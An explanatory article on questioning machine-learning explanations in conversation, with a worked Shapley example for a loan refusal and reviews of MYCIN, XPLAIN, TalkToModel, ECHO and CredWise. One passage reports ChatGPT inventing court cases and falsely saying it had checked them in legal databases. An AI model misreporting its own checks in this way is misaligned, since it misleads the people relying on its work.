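# Questioning a model's explanations in natural language, and whether the answers reflect what the model computed

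## What it means to question a model's explanation

A woman applies for a loan, and the bank refuses her because a statistical model rates her risk of default as too high. She asks why, and the bank's online assistant replies that her debt ratio, the share of her income that goes to repaying debts, counted most. She then asks why the debt ratio mattered so much.

Her first question is a standard one in explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give its reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022, *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*). Researchers have paid less attention to follow-up questions. Mathur and Desai (2026) observe in *Explanations as Dialogues* that researchers still mostly study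 explanations as fixed objects, such as charts and summary panels, while people increasingly meet them in conversation, where they can interrupt, rephrase a question, or come back days later.

*What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026) gives an example of an explanation that people cannot question further. In 2020 Sweden's public employment service introduced a neural network that predicts whether a newly registered jobseeker will find work within six months, and the service uses the prediction to recommend a level of support. Caseworkers see ten factors that influenced the assessment, but not how each one contributed. One caseworker told interviewers that after a refusal it was sometimes impossible to understand "what tilts the scale".

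### One model explaining another, and a model explaining itself

The loan case involves two models. The explained model is the credit scorer whose output the applicant is questioning. It turns an application form into a number and cannot use language. The answering model is the language model that writes the reply. It has only the information about the scorer that the bank's engineers give it, perhaps a list of scores or permission to run the scorer again. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) built a typical pipeline of this sort in *Quality Without Usefulness*. One program forecast a household's weekly electricity use, a second calculated how much each input had moved the forecast, and GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 turned those numbers into a few bullet points of prose. Interfaces that explain a predictor's output are much older than language models. Berman recounts that in the 1970s MYCIN,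 a program that identified bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics, could cite the rules that had led to its conclusion.

A language model can also explain its own output. In such a self-explanation, the model being explained is also the one answering. Mathur and Desai give the example of David, who tells a travel assistant that he likes the outdoors, has a small budget and is bringing a child. The assistant recommends a destination, and when David asks why, it replies that it put family-friendly parks ahead of cities because of what he said earlier. David has no way to tell whether his preferences shaped the recommendation or the model used them afterwards to construct a good-sounding reason.

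Anyone with access to the credit scorer can check a reply about it by running the scorer again and comparing the result with the reply. David's assistant is harder to check, because the same model makes the recommendation and writes the reason for it. The reason might draw on information no outsider has, but it might not, because the model generates it as new text that need not depend on whatever produced the recommendation.

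### Putting a number on one input

The usual raw material for an answer about the loan is a feature attribution, a number for how much one input raised or lowered one output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined a class of additive attributions, in which a base value plus one number per input adds up to the model's output. They also introduced SHAP, now a very common way of getting those numbers. SHAP rests on a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. The inputs take the place of the players, and the output takes the place of the winnings:

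$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $\phi_i$ is the attribution of input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are "present". The square bracket is the change in output when input $i$ joins the inputs in $S$. The fraction weights this change by the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. The attribution $\phi_i$ is therefore the average change in output from adding input $i$, taken over every order in which the inputs can be added one at a time.

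A model needs a value for every input, so someone has to choose a value for each absent one. Nair and colleagues compare the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the bank would accept, and use the reference applicant's values for the absent inputs. With two inputs, this takes four runs of the model. Suppose the runs give the following results.

| Debt ratio | Credit history | Estimated risk |
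|---|---|---|
| reference applicant's | reference applicant's | 0.20 |
| refused applicant's (high) | reference applicant's | 0.40 |
| reference applicant's | refused applicant's (short) | 0.30 |
| refused applicant's (high) | refused applicant's (short) | 0.70 |

If the debt ratio changes first, the risk goes from 0.20 to 0.40, a rise of 0.20. If it changes second, after the credit history, the risk goes from 0.30 to 0.70, a rise of 0.40. The average, 0.30, is the debt ratio's attribution. Credit history adds 0.10 when it changes first and 0.30 when it changes second, so its attribution is 0.20. The two attributions add up to 0.50, the difference between the refused applicant's risk of 0.70 and the reference applicant's 0.20.

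The four runs also give a better answer to the applicant's question than the number 0.30. Her debt ratio alone adds 0.20 to the risk and her short credit history alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.50, which is 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley formula splits that surplus equally, so 0.10 of the 0.30 attributed to her debt ratio is there only because she also has a short credit history. An assistant that had only the final attributions could not tell her this.

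Nair and colleagues prefer to divide the difference in log-odds, the scale on which lenders usually fit such models, but the procedure also works on probabilities. The number of runs doubles with each added input, so three inputs need eight runs, and the 18 inputs of the credit model in Tiwari (2026), *CredWise*, would need 262,144 for a single applicant. In practice, programs therefore sample the orderings or, for models made of decision trees, use a faster exact algorithm.

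SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, fills in absent inputs by averaging over the data, whereas the calculation above takes them from one chosen person. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) named the single-reference version Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) interpret both kinds of attribution as explaining an output in contrast to some other input or group of inputs. "Debt counted for 0.30" is then short for "debt accounts for 0.30 of the difference between you and this accepted applicant". Changing the comparison group can change which input ranks highest, as Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) found in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*.

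### What a follow-up question needs

"Why did my debt ratio count for so much?" is ambiguous. The applicant may be asking how the ratio compared with her other details, whether the model always gives it this much weight, whether paying off a card would have changed the result, or whether the bank is entitled to use the ratio this way. Each question needs different evidence, and the model answering her can write a fluent reply even when it has the wrong evidence.

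Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) made the best-known inventory of such questions in *Questioning the AI*. They drew up a list from the research literature, and 20 designers of AI products at IBM added questions that their own users ask. The resulting question bank has nine categories, including "why", "why not", "what if", "how to be that" (what would have to change to get another result) and "how to still be this" (what could change without affecting the result). A later chapter by Liao and Varshney (2021), *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, pairs each category with methods that can answer it, such as SHAP for "why" and counterfactuals for "how to be that". These categories follow the user's wording, but sorting questions by the evidence their answers require is more useful for judging an answer, and it gives four groups.

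**Which inputs mattered.** Attributions for the single case are enough. Debt accounts for 0.30 of the gap and credit history for 0.20.

**Whether this weight is usual.** Answering this requires attribution statistics, which summarise attributions over many cases. For example, one could compare the applicant's weight of 0.30 for the debt ratio with the average among refused applicants. Tiwari computed similar statistics for a model of 1.3 million loans from the lender Lending Club. The ranking of inputs by overall SHAP importance hardly changed between 2017 and 2018 (a rank correlation of 0.996), so it is reasonable to speak of a usual order of importance for that model. A stable overall ranking doesn't show whether one person's weight is unusual, because that also depends on the spread of the individual values.

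To find out **what would happen if an input changed**, somebody has to run the model again. A counterfactual is a changed version of the input that shows whether the output changes too. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan with £45,000. They look for the smallest change that produces the wanted result, but add that several different counterfactuals are often more helpful than the nearest one. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the output for one case changes as one input varies across its range and the others stay fixed. In the loan example, the applicant's curve for the debt ratio passes through 0.30 at the reference applicant's ratio and 0.70 at hers. For someone with the same debts and a long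 credit history, the curve goes only from 0.20 to 0.40.

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced these plots because averages can hide such differences. In one of its simulations, the average curve for an input was nearly flat because the individual curves rose steeply for some cases and fell steeply for others.

An attribution is a poor substitute for re-running the model with a changed input. If the applicant had the reference applicant's debt ratio, the model would output a risk of 0.30, a drop of 0.40, because the surplus from the combination would disappear as well. Someone told that debt contributed 0.30 would naturally expect a drop of only 0.30, to 0.40. If the bank refuses anyone above 0.50, matching the reference applicant on either debt ratio or credit history would have been enough to get her the loan, although the two attributions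 differ by half. As Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual describes only what the model would output, and it holds even if the model is wrong about the world. It does not tell her whether paying off her debts would make her more likely to repay the loan.

**Whether a rule allows the input to count.** The evidence for this is the domain policy, the written rules of the field in which the decision is made, such as a lending policy or a clinical guideline. Re-running the scorer can't answer the question. Tiwari lists consistency with lending policy among the things a reviewer wants to know, and *CredWise* keeps the passages it retrieves from a policy document separate from the prediction and the SHAP values. None of Liao and colleagues' nine categories covers permission. The omission is understandable because their list grew out of the explanation methods available at the time,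 but a refused applicant could easily care most about whether the input was allowed to count.

### Faithful answers and convincing ones

Suppose the bank's assistant tells the applicant that her debt ratio weighed heavily because her income is irregular, and lenders worry about fixed repayments on an unsteady income. This explanation is false, because neither of the model's two inputs records whether her income is steady. But it is plausible enough that a loan officer might well agree with it, and if the applicant believes it, she may spend a month collecting payslips that cannot affect her score.

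*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led the model to its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The reply about irregular income is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst combination when the stakes are high. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

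Self-explanations can go wrong in the same way, and Berman retells a well-known example. In 2023, two American lawyers suing an airline over a passenger's injured knee filed a brief that cited six earlier cases ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had sensibly asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered as if it had searched, saying that it had double-checked and that the case was in the standard legal databases.

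Faithfulness alone does not make an explanation good. Berman writes out a fully faithful explanation of a loan refusal by a model made of 100 decision trees. It begins with the fact that 88 of the trees predicted that the applicant would not repay, then lists the dozen or so conditions that the first tree applied, then those of the second, and so on. Nobody would read all of it, so a readable explanation has to leave something out, and readers cannot tell from the text what is missing.

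Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, since the nicer-looking explanations would lead them to trust the correct outputs, yet every highlight would misrepresent what the model had relied on. They recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. By that standard, a reply that puts debt first and credit history second is fairly faithful to the loan model, and one that also describes how the two reinforced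 each other is more faithful.

Plausibility and faithfulness may still tend to occur together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) measured faithfulness by activation patching, a technique that copies a network's internal values from one run into another to see what they affect. On two datasets, the explanations that GPT-4o rated as more plausible also tended to be more faithful. However, the sample was small, and a correlation across models gives a person little reason to trust a particular explanation.

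Researchers disagree about where a faithful answer should come from. Some want a separate tool to compute every answer, by calculating attributions or re-running the model being explained, and would use the language model only to put the result into words. Others would ask the model itself, because a language model may have information about its own workings that observers can't get from its behaviour. Sceptics distrust fluent accounts altogether, because a model that has learned to write convincing reasons can write them whether or not they are the real ones. Some would take the answer from the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output.

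## The view that a separate tool should compute the answer

If the bank replaces its credit scorer with one that ignores the debt ratio, a program that calculates attributions will give the debt ratio a value of zero. But a language model that writes from its general knowledge of lending will produce the same sensible paragraph about debt as before, because the paragraph never depended on the scorer. This is the main reason to have the language model interpret the question and phrase the reply, while a program run on the explained model supplies every number.

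Dividing the work also makes mistakes easier to find. When an applicant gets a wrong answer, the bank can look up which command the language model issued and what came back, run the command again, and compare the result with the wording of the reply. If the language model generated the whole answer itself, the bank couldn't tell from the text whether the model had misread the question or invented a number. The drawback is that someone has to build a program for each kind of question, and the language model has to pick the right one.

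### MYCIN's answers came from its own rules

MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing infections, could explain its conclusions more easily than the bank's assistant can. It reached them by applying if-then rules that medical experts had supplied, so it only had to display those rules.

The feature began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed MYCIN's current rule in the programming language LISP. His colleagues saw that translating the rule into English would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. Randall Davis then expanded the command into two, WHY and HOW.

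In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revised version of a 1977 paper, Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a consultation that uses both. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN restates the doctor's question as it has interpreted it, then displays Rule 037. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule concludes with a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. A second WHY brings up Rule 003, which uses the family to work out the organism's identity. HOW goes in the other direction. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, it cites Rule 027, and for the Gram stain it replies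 "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

MYCIN could answer questions about its reasoning because it kept a record of every goal it pursued, every rule it tried and the reason any rule failed. Fixed templates turned each clause of a rule into English, so an answer was unlikely to differ from the reasoning. Explanations of how MYCIN chose which rules to try were less certain to match what it did, because the explanation routines did not read the code that made that choice. Programmers had built their own knowledge of that code into the routines, so anyone who changed the code would have had to remember to change the explanations too.

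Doctors could also type questions in their own words. MYCIN replaced each word with a standard synonym from a dictionary of about 1,400 words, then compared the result with about 50 patterns to identify the type of question. A routine that handled only that type then looked up the record and filled in an answer template.

MYCIN's weak point was interpreting questions. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that the program could not use earlier questions to interpret a new one, so the doctor had to state each question in full. The team also found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the doctor knew and what the dialogue had already covered.

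### TalkToModel turns a question into a command

A credit scorer made of hundreds of decision trees has no record that a person could usefully read. A program can still experiment on it by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. The results are weaker evidence than MYCIN's record because they leave out the steps between input and output, but the method works on any model that someone can run.

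Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) built a question-answering system on this basis, described in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. TalkToModel works with any classifier that takes tabular data as input. In one example, the model being explained predicts diabetes, and the conversation has four steps.

1. The user asks what the model predicts for patients older than 30, and what would happen to the predictions if their body mass index (BMI) were 10 points higher.
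2. A language model called T5 translates this into a command in a small formal language. The language has 24 operations, and this command needs three of them: select the patients over 30, raise their BMI by 10, and predict.
3. An ordinary program runs the command. The explained model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of these patients as they are, and for 69.9% with the higher BMI.
4. The system puts the results into a prewritten template, which also repeats the condition "age greater than 30".

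The formal language includes operations that refer to earlier parts of the conversation, which MYCIN lacked. When the user then asks how important BMI is "on the over thirty group", the system can reuse the earlier selection. It replies that BMI has an average importance rank of 2.86 among the eight inputs.

T5 needs training for each new dataset. Slack and colleagues wrote question-and-command pairs with blanks, which the system fills with the dataset's column names and values, typically producing 20,000 to 40,000 training examples. While T5 writes a command, the system blocks any word that the grammar does not allow at that point, so every command will run. The reply templates also guard against errors, since a template cannot contain a made-up fact, but they read stiffly. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach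 and colleagues found that people preferred replies written by a GPT model, although experts rated those replies less factually correct than templated ones.

TalkToModel also chooses the attribution method. Besides SHAP, it tries several versions of LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the explained model's outputs near one case. Each method ranks the inputs, and the system tests each ranking by adding random noise to the top-ranked inputs and measuring how far the output moves:

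$$\text{Fudge}(f, x, m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m)\bigr|$$

Here $f$ is the explained model, $x$ is the case, $\epsilon_n$ is a draw of random noise, and $m$ has a 1 for each input that receives noise and a 0 for the others. The system calculates this score for the top input, then for the top two, and so on up to half of the inputs, and adds up the scores. It selects the method with the highest total, because noise in the inputs that matter most should change the output most. But the noise is small, so the test measures the model's sensitivity only near the case. If small changes to the applicant's debt ratio don't affect the scorer's output, the ratio will score low even when it accounts for most of the gap between her and an accepted applicant.

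To test how often T5 produces the right command, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets and paid online workers to reword them. They counted a command as correct only if it exactly matched the expected one. The largest T5 model got 76.8% right for diabetes, 66.4% for a dataset on reoffending and 63.5% for German credit applications. Later papers tend to quote only the diabetes figure. Accuracy was between 24% and 51% on questions whose commands combined operations in ways missing from the training examples.

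In the user study, 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning each answered ten questions about a diabetes model, five with TalkToModel and five with a point-and-click dashboard. Of the healthcare workers, 73% agreed that they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future. Of the machine-learning group, 85% found it easier to use, but only 7 of the 13 expected to prefer it in future. One person in that group said they would almost always rather look at the data directly.

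The differences in performance were larger. Of the questions they completed, healthcare workers got 92% right with TalkToModel and 66% with the dashboard, while the machine-learning group got 100% and 62.5% right. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. A typical question asked whether glucose was more important than age for data point 49, so the study mostly measured how well people could retrieve a result that both interfaces could compute. Nearly half of the dashboard errors came from two questions about the most important inputs for one prediction, which required opening the right tab, selecting the right case and sorting a list.

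The system's conversation handling failed on only 6 of more than 1,000 messages in the study, which is surprising given a parsing accuracy of 77% or less. The study's questions were basic, which probably explains part of the gap. The study also may not have counted a misread question as a failure if it still produced a valid command.

### Language models that choose their own tools

Slack and colleagues took 31 standard questions from the question bank of Liao and colleagues, leaving out those about the social setting, and TalkToModel could answer 30 of them. Its successors mainly extended the approach to other kinds of model and improved how it interprets questions.

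*InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted TalkToModel to models that classify text, such as a detector of offensive tweets. A user can ask which words counted most or how to rewrite a tweet so that the label changes. When a question fits several operations, or lacks a detail such as which tweet it refers to, the system asks for clarification. Its parser got 79% to 84% of study participants' own questions exactly right.

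InterroLang also offers free-text reasons, which break the rule that every claim must come from a run of the explained model. A second language model receives the tweet and the label and writes a reason why the label fits. Participants rated these reasons helpful 62.5% of the time, compared with 42% for the word attributions, which did come from the explained model. This is unsurprising, since a written reason is easier to read than a list of words, but it shows that users' ratings are a poor guide to whether an answer reflects what the explained model computed.

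In *LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024), a single language model interprets the question, performs the task under discussion, explains its output and replies. Attribution software produces some of the explanations, and the model writes others itself. The paper's main technical result is that the model parsed questions more accurately when it first picked an operation from the complete list and then filled in the details. It got 88% of 119 test questions right this way, compared with 67% using TalkToModel's method of blocking ungrammatical words.

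Newer systems drop the special grammar and use tool calling. The developer gives a general-purpose language model a list of functions, each with a name, a plain-English description and the inputs it needs. When a user asks a question, the model names a function and fills in the inputs, an ordinary program runs the function, and the result goes back to the model. *SimXAI* (2026) prints the description of a function that finds counterfactuals. The description tells the model to call the function when a user wants to know how to change a case to get a particular prediction, and it includes an example question. Developers don't have to train a parser, and they can support a new kind of question by writing and describing another function.

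In *Explainability Assistant*, Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (2026) used 20 functions to apply this approach to a model that forecasts a building's electricity use. They moved the system to a heart-disease classifier by changing only the function descriptions. The functions run on the operator's own server, and the company that supplies the language model receives only the question, the descriptions and at most a summary of the results. That limit would matter to an operator such as a bank.

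They report up to 94% parsing accuracy and compare it with TalkToModel's 76.8%, but the test questions were different. With the same functions, Gemini-2.5-Flash got 93% to 94% on two sets of 100 questions, while GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B got 74% to 79%. So the choice of language model explains at least as much of the better score as tool calling does. All four models they tried were low-cost, and current frontier models would probably do better.

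### How ECHO plans an answer

In *ECHO*, Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues (2025) give the language model more freedom than the other systems do. They collected 18 types of explanation from earlier research and matched each to tools. The types include "why", "what if", how certain the model is, and which similar cases it has seen.

Some of ECHO's tools are the same for every model it explains. One searches the model's source code, and another writes and runs a short program to query its data. ECHO creates others automatically by turning each function in the model's code into a tool, and a language model writes the tool's description. A movie recommender, for example, supplies tools for predicting, rating and looking up films. When a user asks ECHO to change the rating of *Inception*, it looks up the film's number and then passes it to the rating tool, although nobody programmed that sequence.

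A question first goes to a planner, in which three copies of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, each propose a sequence of tools and give reasons for it. A further call merges the proposals into one plan. Vanbrabant and colleagues added the extra copies because a single planner often chose too many tools, too few, or irrelevant ones. The user sees the merged plan and can add, remove or reorder steps before running it. ECHO then runs the tools in order and makes two final language-model calls to reason over the results and extract an answer.

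In one case study, a decision tree classifies Bob as at risk of heart disease. Vanbrabant and colleagues set up the case so that a slight rise in Bob's blood pressure would change the prediction. ECHO explains the prediction mainly by his age and raised cholesterol. Asked how Bob could get a better prediction, it retrieves the tree's structure and some similar cases, then recommends lowering his cholesterol, improving his blood pressure and exercising more. Vanbrabant and colleagues point out that the tree does not include cholesterol and that ECHO has relied on general medical knowledge instead. ECHO's earlier explanation also cites cholesterol, so it looks wrong too, though they do not remark on it.

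When the user next asks what would happen if Bob's blood pressure rose to 110, ECHO runs the decision tree again, and the tree classifies him as not at risk with 93% certainty. This is good evidence for the stricter version of the view. ECHO had the whole tree in front of it and failed to find the change by reading, but it got the right answer as soon as a program did the calculation. (Nobody should take the result as medical advice, since the tree is evidently a poor guide to Bob's heart.)

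### Errors in choosing and using tools

Bob's case shows that access to tools does not guarantee a grounded answer. ECHO has a tool called Knowledge Retrieval that uses only the language model's own memory. A reader who sees this tool in a plan could easily think the answer is based on a document or a calculation.

A correct plan can also lead to a wrong answer. Vanbrabant and colleagues asked twice what data the movie recommender used. The plan was sound both times, but only one run produced a correct answer, because the language model takes part in running the tools and its output varies. In a third case study, about a neural network that predicts students' results, ECHO described LIME as contributing to the network's predictions, but LIME only analyses them afterwards. ECHO answers questions about how to get a different result by finding the most similar case in the data that has the wanted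 result, and that case may differ from the user's in more ways than necessary. Vanbrabant and colleagues tested the system on their own examples without correcting its plans, and left a user study for future work.

Explanation systems can also make errors by ignoring earlier parts of a conversation. *SimXAI* gives examples of existing systems that answer follow-up questions this way. MYCIN had the same weakness, which is especially harmful here because the person asking wants to continue from an earlier answer.

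When the assistant issues the wrong command, the program usually still returns a correct number, but for a different question. Suppose the applicant asks why her debt ratio counted for so much, and the assistant requests the average importance of debt over all applicants. The program will calculate that average accurately, but it does not answer her question. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake. Such mistakes are also more likely over a whole conversation. If accuracy is 94% per question and errors are independent, about 27% of five-question conversations contain at least one wrong command. At 76% accuracy, about 75% do. Exact matching may overstate the problem a little, since two different commands can sometimes give the same answer.

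The best protection is to show the user how the system has interpreted the question. MYCIN did so whenever a doctor typed WHY. TalkToModel's templates repeat the group and the change that the user asked about. Krjutškov and colleagues require the language model to write a sentence saying what it will do, alongside the list of functions. ECHO's editable plan gives the user more control, but a loan applicant is unlikely to know whether her question needs a tool called Table Communicator. She can judge a sentence such as "I will compare the effect of your debt ratio with its effect for other applicants".

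### Three results behind one reply

Answering the applicant's question, "Why did my debt ratio count for so much?", takes at least three calculations. Current systems can already do most of these calculations. For example, *Explanation Navigator* (2026) lists functions that compute SHAP values for a single case, SHAP values over a group, and a new prediction with changed inputs.

The assistant first requests the attributions for her case, which are 0.30 for her debt ratio and 0.20 for her credit history. They support the claim that her debt ratio mattered more, but they do not show whether 0.30 is a lot.

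To find that out, the assistant needs the debt ratio's attribution for many other applicants. If the bank has calculated it for 10,000 people and hers is higher than 9,600 of theirs, the assistant can say that debt raised the estimate more for her than for 96% of them. An average would support only a weaker claim, even with a margin of error. For example, TalkToModel gives a 95% interval of 2.69 to 3.04 for BMI's mean rank, but this shows how precisely the system has estimated the mean, not how much the rank varies between patients.

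Comparing her with a narrower group gives a different and perhaps more useful answer. In the two-input scorer, someone with her debt ratio and the reference applicant's credit history would have an attribution of 0.20 for debt, so her 0.30 is high even among people with as much debt as she has. All of these attributions must use the same reference applicant. If one program compares her with an accepted applicant and another compares everyone with the average of the data, the percentile will be meaningless even if both programs are correct.

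The assistant then runs the scorer again with the reference applicant's debt ratio, which brings her under the bank's limit of 0.50. The assistant needs this result to say what would have happened with less debt.

| Calculation | Result | What the reply can now state | What it still cannot state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions for her case | Debt ratio 0.30, credit history 0.20 | "Compared with our reference applicant, your debt ratio raised your estimated risk more than your credit history did." | "Your debt ratio had an unusually large effect." |
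| Her attribution's place among 10,000 applicants | Higher than 9,600 of them | "Debt raised the estimate more for you than for 96% of applicants." | "With less debt, you would have been under the limit." |
| New run with the reference applicant's debt ratio | Risk of 0.30 instead of 0.70 | "With that debt ratio and the same credit history, your estimated risk would have been under our limit." | "If you pay off your debts, you will get the loan." |

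Running the scorer is not enough to establish the last statement. Paying off a debt might use up her savings or close an old account, which could change other facts the bank considers. The bank might also have a different scorer by the time she applies again.

If the assistant has kept the model runs used to compute the attributions, it can also explain the "so much" in her question, because those runs show how her two inputs reinforce each other. A good reply would start by saying that her debt ratio had such a large effect because her credit history is also short.

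She may still want to know why high debt together with a short history should count against anyone. MYCIN's users ran into the same limit. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* acknowledges that the program could display a rule but contained no information about why the conclusion followed from the conditions, and that this especially handicapped students, who did not already know the rules. Running the credit scorer again will not produce that kind of reason either, because the reason lies in what lenders know about borrowers and in their written policy.

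## Adding the rules of the domain to the answer

A credit-scoring model trained on past loans gives weight to whatever correlated with default in those loans, whether or not a lender could justify using it. Any justification has to come from outside the model, and a bank will usually look for one in its lending policy.

Finding the right passage and giving it to a language model is now fairly easy, but deciding what the reply may claim about that passage is harder. Researchers faced the same problem around 1980 in programs with hand-written rules.

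### Rules without reasons

One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under 8. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, gives the reasons for this rule. Tetracycline builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, and doctors regard that as a harm to avoid. MYCIN prescribed correctly even though it contained none of these reasons.

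Clancey noticed the gap when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. Asking experts did not always fill it, because doctors often couldn't explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct, or they gave reasons so slowly that they clearly hadn't been using them. It was also unclear where an explanation should stop, since a full account of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thought most people are satisfied once an explanation connects to a pattern they already know, such as "this drug does harm".

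He also gives an example of a discredited explanation that is still useful. Medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists later rejected the explanation, but it still helps people remember the rule.

### XPLAIN kept the reasons for its rules

William Swartout worked on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask him questions aloud. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis.

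The program could not have given that answer because it produced explanations by translating its own code into English. Its account of high blood calcium, for example, included the step "I set the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia to 0.75". The programmer had needed the medical reasons to write the code, but the program could run without them. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares such programs to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

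His remedy was to have another program write the advisor and record why it wrote each part.

1. Swartout supplied medical facts, which he called the domain model. For example, low potassium and high digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.
2. He also supplied general methods, called domain principles. One was to check for any finding that worsens a drug's dangerous effects and, if the patient has it, to give less of the drug.
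3. The program writer searched the facts for findings that fitted this principle. It found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a check for each.
4. It saved the matching facts alongside the code. When a doctor asked why the advisor wanted the potassium level, XPLAIN used them to explain the danger.

Looking for justifications also exposed a mistake. The old program treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as something that made patients more sensitive to digitalis, and so reduced the dose. While writing the principle for such cases, Swartout realised that myxedema did not fit it. He checked the medical literature and found that the disease slows the removal of digitalis by the kidneys, so the drug accumulates. The old program could report exactly what it did about myxedema, but those reports would not have revealed that it was wrong to class the disease as a cause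 of increased sensitivity.

In XPLAIN, the justification for a rule was also part of its cause. The program writer added the potassium check only because the domain model contained the fact about potassium. But the justification covered only the direction of an effect, not its size. In one example, high calcium reduces the dose from 0.25 to 0.20 because the advisor multiplies the dose by 0.8. XPLAIN got such constants by asking the developer. A doctor who asked why calcium counted for so much, as the applicant asks about debt, would have received the formula but no reason for the 0.8.

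Swartout considered working backwards from a finished program to the reasons for it, but he thought this would take as much medical knowledge as writing the program, and that the same code might fit several different rationales. Clancey (1993), looking back at his own work in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, went further, writing that any number of rationalisations for or against a rule are possible. He had come to prefer a record of what was wrong with the previous version and how the new one dealt with it.

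A bank with a trained credit scorer has to find a justification for the weight on debt after training, because the training procedure set that weight from the data and nobody chose it for a reason.

### CredWise puts a policy beside the score

CredWise, the credit system that Tiwari published in September 2026, scores loans with XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Tiwari trained the scorer on loans from 2007 to 2016 and tested it on loans from 2018. The scorer outputs a probability of default, which a second step adjusts to match actual default rates more closely. CredWise predicts default if the adjusted probability is 0.23 or more.

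The predictions are only moderately good. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the scorer ranks the defaulter as riskier about 71% of the time. Of the 2018 borrowers for whom it predicted default, 26% did default. So even a sound general reason to worry about debt doesn't show that a particular applicant will default.

SHAP supplies the attributions. For policy questions, CredWise splits the policy document into sections and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way and returns the sections with the closest vectors. Another component answers questions about the whole loan portfolio, such as how many loans of a given kind it contains, by querying a database with read-only access. A router selects the component for each request.

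Tiwari tested these parts separately. On 28 labelled queries covering the policy's nine sections, the vector search ranked the right section first for 26 and second for the other two. An ordinary keyword search ranked it first for 20 queries, and a combination of the two methods did so for 23. The router sent 43 of 45 requests to the right place, and its mistakes included sending database questions to the risk component.

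The results are good, but the test is easy because there are only nine sections to choose from. Finding the right section also does not establish that its rule applies to this applicant. The router sends "why" questions to the scorer and SHAP, which suits "Why did my debt ratio count for so much?" but not "Why should debt count at all?"

Tiwari checked the combined output for a single applicant, whose adjusted probability of default was 0.61. The output contained four inputs that raised the risk, three that lowered it, two policy passages and four items of context. Tiwari confirmed that the required parts were present and valid, but did not test whether the summary's wording was faithful to the scorer or whether the two policy passages were relevant to the four inputs that raised the risk.

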